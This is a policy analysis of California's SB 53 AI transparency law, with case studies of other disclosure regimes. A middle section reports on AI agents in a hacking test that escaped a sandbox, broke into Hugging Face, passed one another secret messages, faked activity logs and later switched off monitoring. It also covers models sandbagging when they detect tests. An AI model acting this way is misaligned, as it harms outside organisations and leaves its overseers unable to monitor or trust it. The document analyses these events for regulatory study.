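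In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework called for safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. The dispute was over the meaning of a passage that OpenAI had written and was free to rewrite. A promise as specific as Alder's, to have an outside laboratory test its safeguards for thirty days, would have left much less room for dispute.

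Outsiders found this possible breach by comparing two public documents, which is how a disclosure law is supposed to work. But this only works for promises whose breach is visible from outside. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

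The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a rough idea of how much companies disclosed before the law took effect. Companies get one point for each of 100 pieces of information they disclose about how they build their leading model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had revised the list, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation they used, and what happened once people were using their models.

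A high score on the index means that a company has disclosed a lot, not that its model is safe. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a related criticism of the ten indicators about training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They accepted that the index lets people compare developers, but found it unclear what each disclosure was supposed to achieve, such as protecting privacy or copyright. Rishi Bommasani, one of those colleagues, also helped to create the index and write the California Report.

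### The July 2026 hack

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 actions. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

KQED reported that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks turned off. The test ran in a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from the internet except through an internal service that fetched software libraries from public collections. The models used a previously unknown flaw in that service to move from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own,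 days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

Investigators later found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a shared message board and left one another secret messages there, and that 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local cited a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. The Attorney General later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI models had obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

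### Was it a critical safety incident?

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the hack clearly did not fit three of them.

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or injury results | No reported injury | No |
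| A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm | No reported deaths, or damage near $1 billion | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents faked activity logs during a test of hacking ability | Arguable |

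SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion doesn't apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. An agent that fakes its logs in a hacking test is deceiving its developer in a way the test was not designed to provoke.

It is harder to say whether the deception showed a "materially" higher catastrophic risk. One could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without human direction, and SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks among its catastrophic risks. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, that the usual filters were off, and that breaking into one company is very far from killing 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. Both readings are reasonable, and no court has ruled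 on which is correct.

The public evidence for deception appeared only after Snow had spoken, in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, published their findings on the agents' behaviour. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not address the faked logs.

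In early October OpenAI disclosed something closer to the fourth kind of incident. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company said that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Because the agents were doing work for OpenAI, it would be harder to argue that a test had provoked this behavior. Nobody outside the company and the state can tell whether OpenAI reported this under SB 53, because the reports are confidential.

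The definition of an incident is thus a standard rather than a precise rule, and the developer applies it first. A developer that reads "materially" strictly will send few reports. The state may then conclude that little is going wrong, and it has no routine way to check.

### How the facts came out

OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate, but on limited terms. Mission Local reported that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. Their report contains a lot about what the agents did but little about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. A legislator writing a rule for developers would need the second kind of information at least as much as the first.

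Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described two claims. One is that OpenAI, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. Both kinds of claim existed long before SB 53. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation, court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

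In the complaint, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had informed his office of more than 80 occasions when AI agents got out of its control during tests. The company reported these incidents itself, and most may have been minor, so they do not amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, an investigation under ordinary state powers produced a count of near misses at one company within a few months. Under SB 53, a developer could lose control of its agents 80 times without injuring anyone and not have to report any of those incidents to the state.

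Even the subpoena may have produced little evidence. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quoted the complaint as alleging that OpenAI had answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that, according to Bonta's office, the full scope of the problem remained unknown because the company had not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including detailed technical and independent reports. He objected that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No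 court has ruled on the allegations.

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, argued that the July incident showed the need for stronger duties to share information. Some companies agreed. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI firms to disclose hacks by their agents, and on 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation.

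OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face hack, but probably not another escape that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a model got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. A legislator who wanted to know how often sandboxes fail would need to hear about both.

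#### What remains secret

Even officials who can read the confidential summaries of risk from internal use may find them hard to compare. Cal OES's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, quotes the clause that lets developers set their own schedule, so two developers' summaries might cover different periods.

The anonymised totals that Cal OES will send the legislature may not help much either. If they show only that developers filed, say, three reports of deceptive models, legislators will know that the problem exists but not how it happened or which safeguard failed. Aggregation protects companies' secrets but removes much of the detail a rule-maker would need. Cal OES could restore some of it by describing causes without naming companies, although there are so few frontier developers that readers might easily guess who was involved.

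### Testing the evidence on an imagined rule

Suppose a legislator wants to turn the concern about biological weapons into a precise rule. The rule would bar developers from releasing a model that scores 65% or more on a named test of biological misuse unless they run a filter that blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests. The legislator would need five kinds of evidence to justify the two numbers.

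| What the legislator needs | What SB 53's filings supply | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A common test that every developer runs in the same way | Each developer's account of the tests it chose | No |
| A link between the score and real harm | The thresholds at which each developer considers a model dangerous | No, though they are a place to start |
| The safeguard's failure rate | A description of the safeguard, with a failure rate only if the developer offers one | Sometimes |
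| The safeguard's cost | Nothing required | No |
| Data on near misses | Reports of some deceptive behaviour, and otherwise only of cases where harm occurred | Hardly at all |

#### From a score to a harm

A test score is only useful if a higher score means more danger. One way to find out is to give volunteers a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to making a pathogen. Some use only the internet, and others also use an AI model. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. With invented results for four models, the legislator might see this:

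| Help available | Model's score on the common test | Volunteers who completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | – | 10% |
| Internet and model A | 50% | 11% |
| Internet and model B | 60% | 12% |
| Internet and model C | 70% | 26% |
| Internet and model D | 80% | 41% |

Models A and B barely raise the success rate, while model C more than doubles it. A threshold of 65% would make sense because it would separate models like A and B from models like C.

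The legislator could not build this table from SB 53's filings. Model A's developer might report a score of 50% on a quiz it wrote itself. Model B's developer might state that its experts judged the risk to be moderate, model C's might have changed its test since its previous model, and model D's might have redacted the result, citing public safety. All four developers could comply with the law, and the legislator still could not place their models on one scale.

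#### How often the safeguard fails

A person may get past a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests by rephrasing a request and trying again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With a filter that blocks 99.9%, it falls to about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, since someone who finds a phrasing that works can reuse it, and a developer may ban a user after several suspicious requests. So legislators need to know how the filter performs against people who keep trying, which they would not learn from a general description of it.

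The legislator also needs to know how often a filter blocks legitimate questions. Suppose scientists and students ask a model a million legitimate biology questions a day. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of them turns away 5,000, and a stricter one that wrongly blocks 2% turns away 20,000. Whether the stricter filter is worthwhile depends on how many additional dangerous requests it stops and how useful the blocked answers would have been. Developers probably have such figures for their own filters, but SB 53 does not require developers to report them.

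#### Near misses

Suppose a user gets past Alder's filter, obtains instructions for making a pathogen and orders the equipment, but the police arrest him before he makes anything. This would be extremely valuable evidence for the legislator about how the safeguard fails. Alder would not have to report it, because no harm occurred and the model did not deceive its developer.

### Why the filings fall short

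Shen and colleagues explain why disclosure laws can disappoint. They studied laws on training data, mainly California's AB 2013 and the European Union's AI Act, rather than safety filings, but the problems they describe also occur under SB 53.

They say a law has a specification gap when it requires different information from what its purpose needs. AB 2013, for example, requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information. A person can learn from this that the data includes information about people, but not whether it includes information about her. To find that out, she would need a way to check whether a particular document was in the dataset. SB 53 has a similar gap if its purpose is to prepare for precise rules, because developers choose their own measures and nobody has to put the results into a common format.

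An enforcement gap arises when nobody can check whether a disclosure is accurate. Shen and colleagues point out that it is extremely hard to verify a description of training data by examining the finished model. An outside researcher who wants to check a developer's biological test can try the released model, but she cannot see internal test results, earlier versions without safeguards, or models the company never releases, such as the one involved in the July hack.

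Redaction makes checking harder still, though there is a good reason for it here. Publishing the questions in a biological-misuse test could help someone make a weapon, and could ruin the test if the questions end up in later models' training data. Developers therefore have some of their best reasons to withhold the information legislators most need. SB 53 does not require developers to routinely send the unredacted versions to an official who could compare them.

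Shen and colleagues give two ways to close a gap of this kind. The law can require fuller disclosure, or researchers can develop verification methods that reveal less. For a biological test, a trusted laboratory could keep the questions secret, run every developer's model on them and publish only the scores. This would provide the common test without giving attackers anything useful.

Selective reporting is a different problem, because every sentence a company publishes may be true. OpenAI's voluntary disclosures after July contained a lot of accurate detail, but the company had chosen which dates and questions the outside investigators could examine. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can leave out a lot before its account becomes misleading. Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps if they know what is missing.

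#### Models that behave differently in tests

Even a common test might understate a model's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. Suppose a model could score 75% on the biological test but recognises that it is being tested and gets enough questions wrong to score 55%. Under the imagined rule, its developer could release it without the filter. The developer might have acted honestly, and its transparency report would state the score accurately.

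The legislator would have to add a requirement about how developers run the test. For example, developers might have to train a copy of the model on similar questions first, to bring out abilities it does not normally show. This would make the test more reliable and more expensive. It would also need research on how well such methods work, which SB 53 does not require any developer to supply.

Monitoring during tests may have the same weakness. According to CyberScoop, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions to those models about how to behave. If the monitoring system misses something, the company will not know there is anything to disclose.

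### A rule that the summer's incidents could support

The evidence from July is much better suited to a different precise rule, about how developers contain dangerous models. OpenAI identified a route out of the sandbox in its account, through the service that fetched software libraries. A legislator could require that when a developer tests a model's hacking ability with its safety filters off, the test computers have no connection to the internet, either directly or through another service. A developer can check in advance whether it complies, and an inspector can check too.

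The burden on developers would be fairly easy to estimate. They would have to copy the software they needed into the sandbox beforehand, which would be inconvenient and limit what some tests could measure. Nobody would need to agree on a test score or prove how much a model helps an amateur biologist.

One incident is still weak evidence for a general rule. The 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reported to the Attorney General would be much better evidence if the legislator knew what caused each one. If 60 of them began with a connected service, the rule would have prevented most of them. If only six did, the rule would mainly give people false confidence, and the legislator should look at how developers monitor their agents instead. OpenAI is in the best position to count how many began that way, but SB 53 does not require it to.

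This gives some support to the stepping-stone argument. A few pages of technical detail about one failure were enough to suggest a requirement that a developer could follow and an inspector could enforce. But the detail came out because Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it, and OpenAI then published its own account. Fifteen states jointly demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They would have had less reason to do so if the company had already provided that information under a disclosure law.

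### Turning common practice into a minimum

Supporters of SB 53 can fairly object that the biological rule sets too high a standard. Few safety rules begin with a measured link between a score and a death. Legislators often require all firms to do what careful firms already do. SB 53 makes this easier because every large developer must write about the same ten topics. If six out of seven frameworks promised that outside experts would test each new model for biological misuse, a legislature could require such testing. It would know that the requirement was practical, since six companies already met it, and only one company would face a new cost.

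This reply is good, and strongest for process rules. Frameworks can show that most developers use outside testers or restrict access to model weights in a particular way. They are much less useful for setting a passing score, because seven companies with seven different tests have no common score to adopt.

A legal minimum based on what most companies do could also permit poor practice. If most companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, the minimum would permit this just as its weaknesses were becoming clear. Practice can also get worse over time. A legislature that copied the industry's promises about pausing development would have written a weaker rule after the four companies loosened those promises than before. That is also an argument for acting early, since a company could not have dropped a promise that the law already required it to keep.

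Companies may respond to this approach by promising less. If a developer expects the legislature to turn common promises into duties, it has a reason to keep its best practices out of its framework. But a company that already uses outside testers has a reason to include that practice, because it would gain if its rivals had to pay for outside testing too. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how expensive the practice is and how many competitors already follow it.

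### Collecting better evidence

*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, is more optimistic about the law than this record might suggest. Ziosi and the other contributors called it a "critical first step" and argued that California's experience could give other governments evidence. They also considered some basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They expected California's early answers to shape how the state manages these risks for years.

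On evidence, they recommended that California strengthen the organisations and methods that assess AI models, and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also recommended preparing for AI systems that can fully automate AI research. The first two recommendations correspond closely to the lack of a common test and the lack of information about near misses.

Eight days later California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations to the legislature, prepared with Cal OES and four outside experts. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two. Independent evaluators would have access to the people and information they needed, and the state would see their unredacted findings.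 The state, rather than each company, would set baseline safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Wiblin supports the plan and wants parts of it to go further.

The agency also considered whether evaluators would be independent enough. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the agency suggested letting state officials assign evaluators instead of having each company hire its own.

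These changes would supply some of the evidence missing for the imagined biological rule. A state standard could specify a common test, and independent evaluators could measure how often a safeguard fails. Wider incident reporting would produce data on near misses in which a developer lost control of a model, though not necessarily on people misusing a model that was working normally. The legislator would still need trials with volunteers to learn how test scores relate to harm, and figures for how many legitimate questions a filter blocks. Developers can supply the figures if the law requires them. The trials need a laboratory, a budget and probably a year or more, so a state that wants a precise rule would have to commission them or find someone else who will.

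## Have disclosure laws in other fields changed what firms do?

Disclosure might make AI developers more careful even if legislators learn little from it. A company that has to publish its safety record may improve it to keep customers or avoid embarrassment. Researchers have looked for this effect in older disclosure laws, including those for factories, restaurants, water suppliers and hospitals. Some of these laws seem to have changed what firms do, but often by less than early studies suggested.

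### From a published figure to a changed firm

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies from the United States and elsewhere. They describe disclosure as a chain of decisions, which their chapter *Toward Collaborative Transparency* calls the "action cycle". In this cycle, a firm publishes information, and people who deal with the firm notice it, understand it and change what they do. The firm then sees that it is losing money or goodwill, and improves.

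A restaurant hygiene grade might lead to a cleaner kitchen in six steps. An inspector grades the kitchen accurately, the owner displays the grade, a diner notices it, understands it and eats somewhere else, and the owner responds by cleaning the kitchen. If each step independently happens 80% of the time, all six happen only about 26% of the time (0.8^6). At 95% a step, all six happen about 74% of the time. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure policies were frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

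The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) were much more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they found several hundred disclosure requirements in the statutes of three states and surveyed research on whether such requirements work. They concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". Lawmakers have to choose the right information, firms have to collect and present it, and people have to use it in a decision they may never have faced before, such as whether to have surgery for prostate cancer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider thought these conditions were rarely all met. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replied that the two professors had overreached and had ignored many situations in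 which disclosure seems to work.

Their criticism is mainly about ordinary people who receive standard documents before making a complicated choice. SB 53's frameworks have different readers, such as journalists, researchers and rival companies, who are willing to work through a long technical document. So the complaint that nobody reads disclosures has less force against SB 53, though the complaint that firms resist disclosing anything useful still applies just as well.

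### Toxic releases

The US Toxics Release Inventory is one of the best-regarded disclosure laws. Since 1987, manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, if they make or use more than a threshold amount of it. GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007) put the number of listed chemicals at 581. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, but the Inventory sets no limit on what a plant may release.

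*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui 2005) finds that releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. How much the Inventory contributed depends on whether anyone reacted to the figures, whether actual releases fell, and whether something else explains the fall.

#### Did investors react?

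In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied the first publication of Toxics Release Inventory data in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. On the day the data came out, the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock value. A loss like that would give managers a reason to cut pollution.

Hamilton used an event study, which estimates how a company's shares would normally have moved on a given day and treats any difference as the effect of the news. Bui pointed out that event studies of the Inventory had wrongly treated each company as a separate piece of evidence. The EPA publishes every company's figures on the same day, so other news that day can move many of the share prices together.

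Suppose, for example, that the shares of 100 companies each typically move by 2% a day for reasons unrelated to pollution. If these movements are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average typically moves by only 0.2%. An average fall of 0.5% on publication day would then look like strong evidence that publication had an effect. But if any two companies' movements have a correlation of just 0.1, the average typically moves by about 0.66%, and a fall of 0.5% would be unremarkable.

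When Bui corrected for this, she found no significant reaction in the share prices of oil companies. She did not repeat the test for other industries, so Hamilton's result may hold in those industries, but it is less certain than it first appeared.

The evidence on whether the plants' neighbours responded is also mixed. Bui and a colleague found that reported releases had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts, but Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, found that additional Inventory data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

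#### Did releases really fall?

Some of the reported decline came from the Inventory's reporting thresholds, which exempt plants that use less than a set amount of a chemical. Suppose the threshold for a solvent is 10,000 pounds, and a factory uses 10,500 pounds and releases 2,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,900, so it no longer has to report. The Inventory shows a fall of 2,000 pounds, although actual releases fell by only 100. In *What do we really know?*, Bennear (2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could be due to plants that stopped reporting in this way. When she sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, ignoring the thresholds could put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time.

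The plants also report their own emissions. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reported air emissions with readings from EPA pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops at the monitors. They also looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many sets of real measurements, about 30% of the figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow the pattern that De Marchi and Hamilton expected from the monitors, which suggests that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for those two chemicals.

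Reporting may have improved since then. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied the same digit test in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and found that the lead figures had become more accurate. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, the agency looks for errors, contacts plants about suspicious reports and takes enforcement action when necessary. But the agency's inspector general warned in 2019 that some of the published data were inaccurate (Price 2019, *EPA's Inspector General Issues Management Alert*).

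#### What else could explain the fall?

Bui studied oil refineries because their technology is well understood and they cannot easily swap a listed chemical for an unlisted one. Between 1988 and 1995, their reported toxic releases to the air fell by about 40%, even though they were refining more oil. Changes in the mix of fuels they produced would, if anything, have increased their releases. So the refineries seem to have become cleaner.

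Refineries also already faced federal limits on ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides, and their toxic releases rose and fell with these pollutants. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution also released fewer toxic chemicals. Bui concluded that much of the improvement was a by-product of the federal limits. She thought the Inventory itself had probably worked through state and local governments that used its data to set stricter policies, since refineries in states with numerical targets for toxic releases were markedly cleaner.

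One weakness of that last comparison is that Bui classified the states by the policies they had in 1999, after most of the period she studied. States whose refineries were already clean may have found it easier to adopt a target. No study can settle the matter completely, because nobody tracked toxic emissions nationally before 1987 and releases might already have been falling by then.

### Restaurant grades

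In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed a rule, effective January 1998, requiring restaurants to post their hygiene inspection results as letter grades in their windows. The county had already been inspecting restaurants for years, so the change was a good test of the effect of publishing the results.

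Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), reported that the grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Hygiene scores had previously made no difference to a restaurant's revenue, but customers began to care about them, and a restaurant with an A now earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. They also reported that the number of people who went to hospital with food poisoning fell by 20%.

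Jin and Leslie used the hospital figure, which showed a fall in illness, to argue that kitchens had become cleaner. Higher inspection scores alone do not prove this, because an inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner money may be reluctant to give one.

Jin and Leslie estimated the effect of restaurant grade cards by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state. If the two areas would otherwise have followed the same trend, the grade cards account for the gap. They also compared food-related illness with other digestive disorders, to rule out a general change in how Los Angeles hospitals admitted patients.

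Their study was influential, and nearly 30 places around the world, including New York City and South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades. Fung and colleagues treated the Los Angeles cards as a model disclosure policy, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once cited them as a success.

#### The contaminated eggs

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated Jin and Leslie's analysis with hospital records from 1983 to 2009 instead of 1995 to 1999. It also used reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses, since most people with salmonella never go to hospital. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before grading began. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Much of the fall in illness that Jin and Leslie observed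 was due to this outbreak ending.

Neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, shows the problem clearly:

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's calculation on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found an apparent benefit of 24% to 27%, the same range as for Los Angeles. Grades could not have caused it, because none of those other counties had changed its policy.

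Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, stood by their original conclusion. They accepted that the decline in Los Angeles was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This could happen if restaurant chains cleaned all their kitchens at once, as they might well do. But such a spillover does not easily explain why Orange County would benefit more than Los Angeles itself, or why the decline began before any restaurant had a grade.

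Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those may be correct. Other work also suggests that diners respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp and San Francisco. Showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get another.

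But without the hospital result, it is again unclear whether restaurants became cleaner or inspectors graded them more generously. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and looked closely at San Diego and New York. It found inflated grades in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

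### Notices to the people affected

Some disclosure laws require firms to send information directly to the people who might be harmed. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report listing contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers have to mail the report, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods, such as a newspaper notice. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers that had to mail their reports cut total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

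The evidence from these water reports is some of the strongest that disclosure can change conduct. Customers could not switch water companies, but they could complain to their supplier or to the local officials who often ran it. The reports also compared the water with binding limits. "Your water broke the legal limit for bacteria" is much easier to understand than a list of concentrations, and a supplier that broke the limit already risked enforcement.

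Still, changes in sampling, rather than cleaner water, might explain part of the improvement. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) found in *Sampling Out* that some Massachusetts suppliers avoided violations of the bacteria rule by taking extra samples. A supplier that took 39 samples in a month broke the rule if two were contaminated. If it took 41, two contaminated samples were just under the 5% limit, so the same water passed.

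Data-breach laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after they adopted such laws, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. The paper estimated that breaches caused at most 35% of identity thefts with a known origin, so the laws would have prevented about 2% of identity theft overall.

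Even that small effect may not reflect better security. A person who receives a notice can freeze her credit or change her passwords, which prevents fraud even if the company does nothing. The law is useful either way, but only better security would be a change in what firms do. SB 53's incident reports cannot prompt victims to protect themselves, because they go confidentially to the state.

### Better scores and worse results

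In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. The idea was that patients would choose better hospitals and worse ones would have to improve. But surgeons can also improve their figures by refusing to operate on patients who are likely to die.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are ordinary cases, and 2% of them would die after surgery. The other 20 are severely ill, and 15% of them would die with surgery, compared with 30% without it.

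| | Operates on everyone | Refuses the severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among ordinary patients | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Expected deaths among severely ill patients | 3 | 6 |
| Expected deaths in total | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Published death rate after surgery | 4.6% | 2% |

The surgeon's published death rate falls by more than half while three more of her patients die. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a surgeon can see signs of risk that the formula leaves out.

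*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly patients to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards on doctors and hospitals, with states that did not. With report cards, patients went to hospitals better suited to their needs, but doctors and hospitals also became more selective about whom they operated on. Overall, the report cards led to higher spending and worse health, especially for the sickest patients, at least in the short run.

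### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest of these cases to AI regulation. Since July 2023, an employer that uses automated software to screen candidates has had to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so under the law an employer can keep using the software however low its ratios are.

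For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that the law does not apply, or does not use such software. Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, because a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant to sue.

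The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The responsible city department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in two years. The low number is unsurprising because applicants have little way of knowing that software rejected them.

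### What separates the successes from the failures

| Law | What it makes public | Who could act on it | Who checked it | Effect on firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Investors, neighbours, governments | The EPA, to a limited extent | Some real reduction, partly due to other rules |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | A letter grade | Diners | County inspectors | Higher scores, but no proven effect on illness |
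| Drinking-water reports | Breaches of legal limits | Customers and local officials | State regulators | Fewer violations |
| Data-breach notices | A particular theft of data | The people whose data it was | Hardly anyone | Slightly less identity theft |
| Surgery report cards | Adjusted death rates | Patients and their doctors | State health agencies | More selective treatment |
| New York City hiring audits | Selection rates by group | Applicants, in theory | Hardly anyone | Few audits published |

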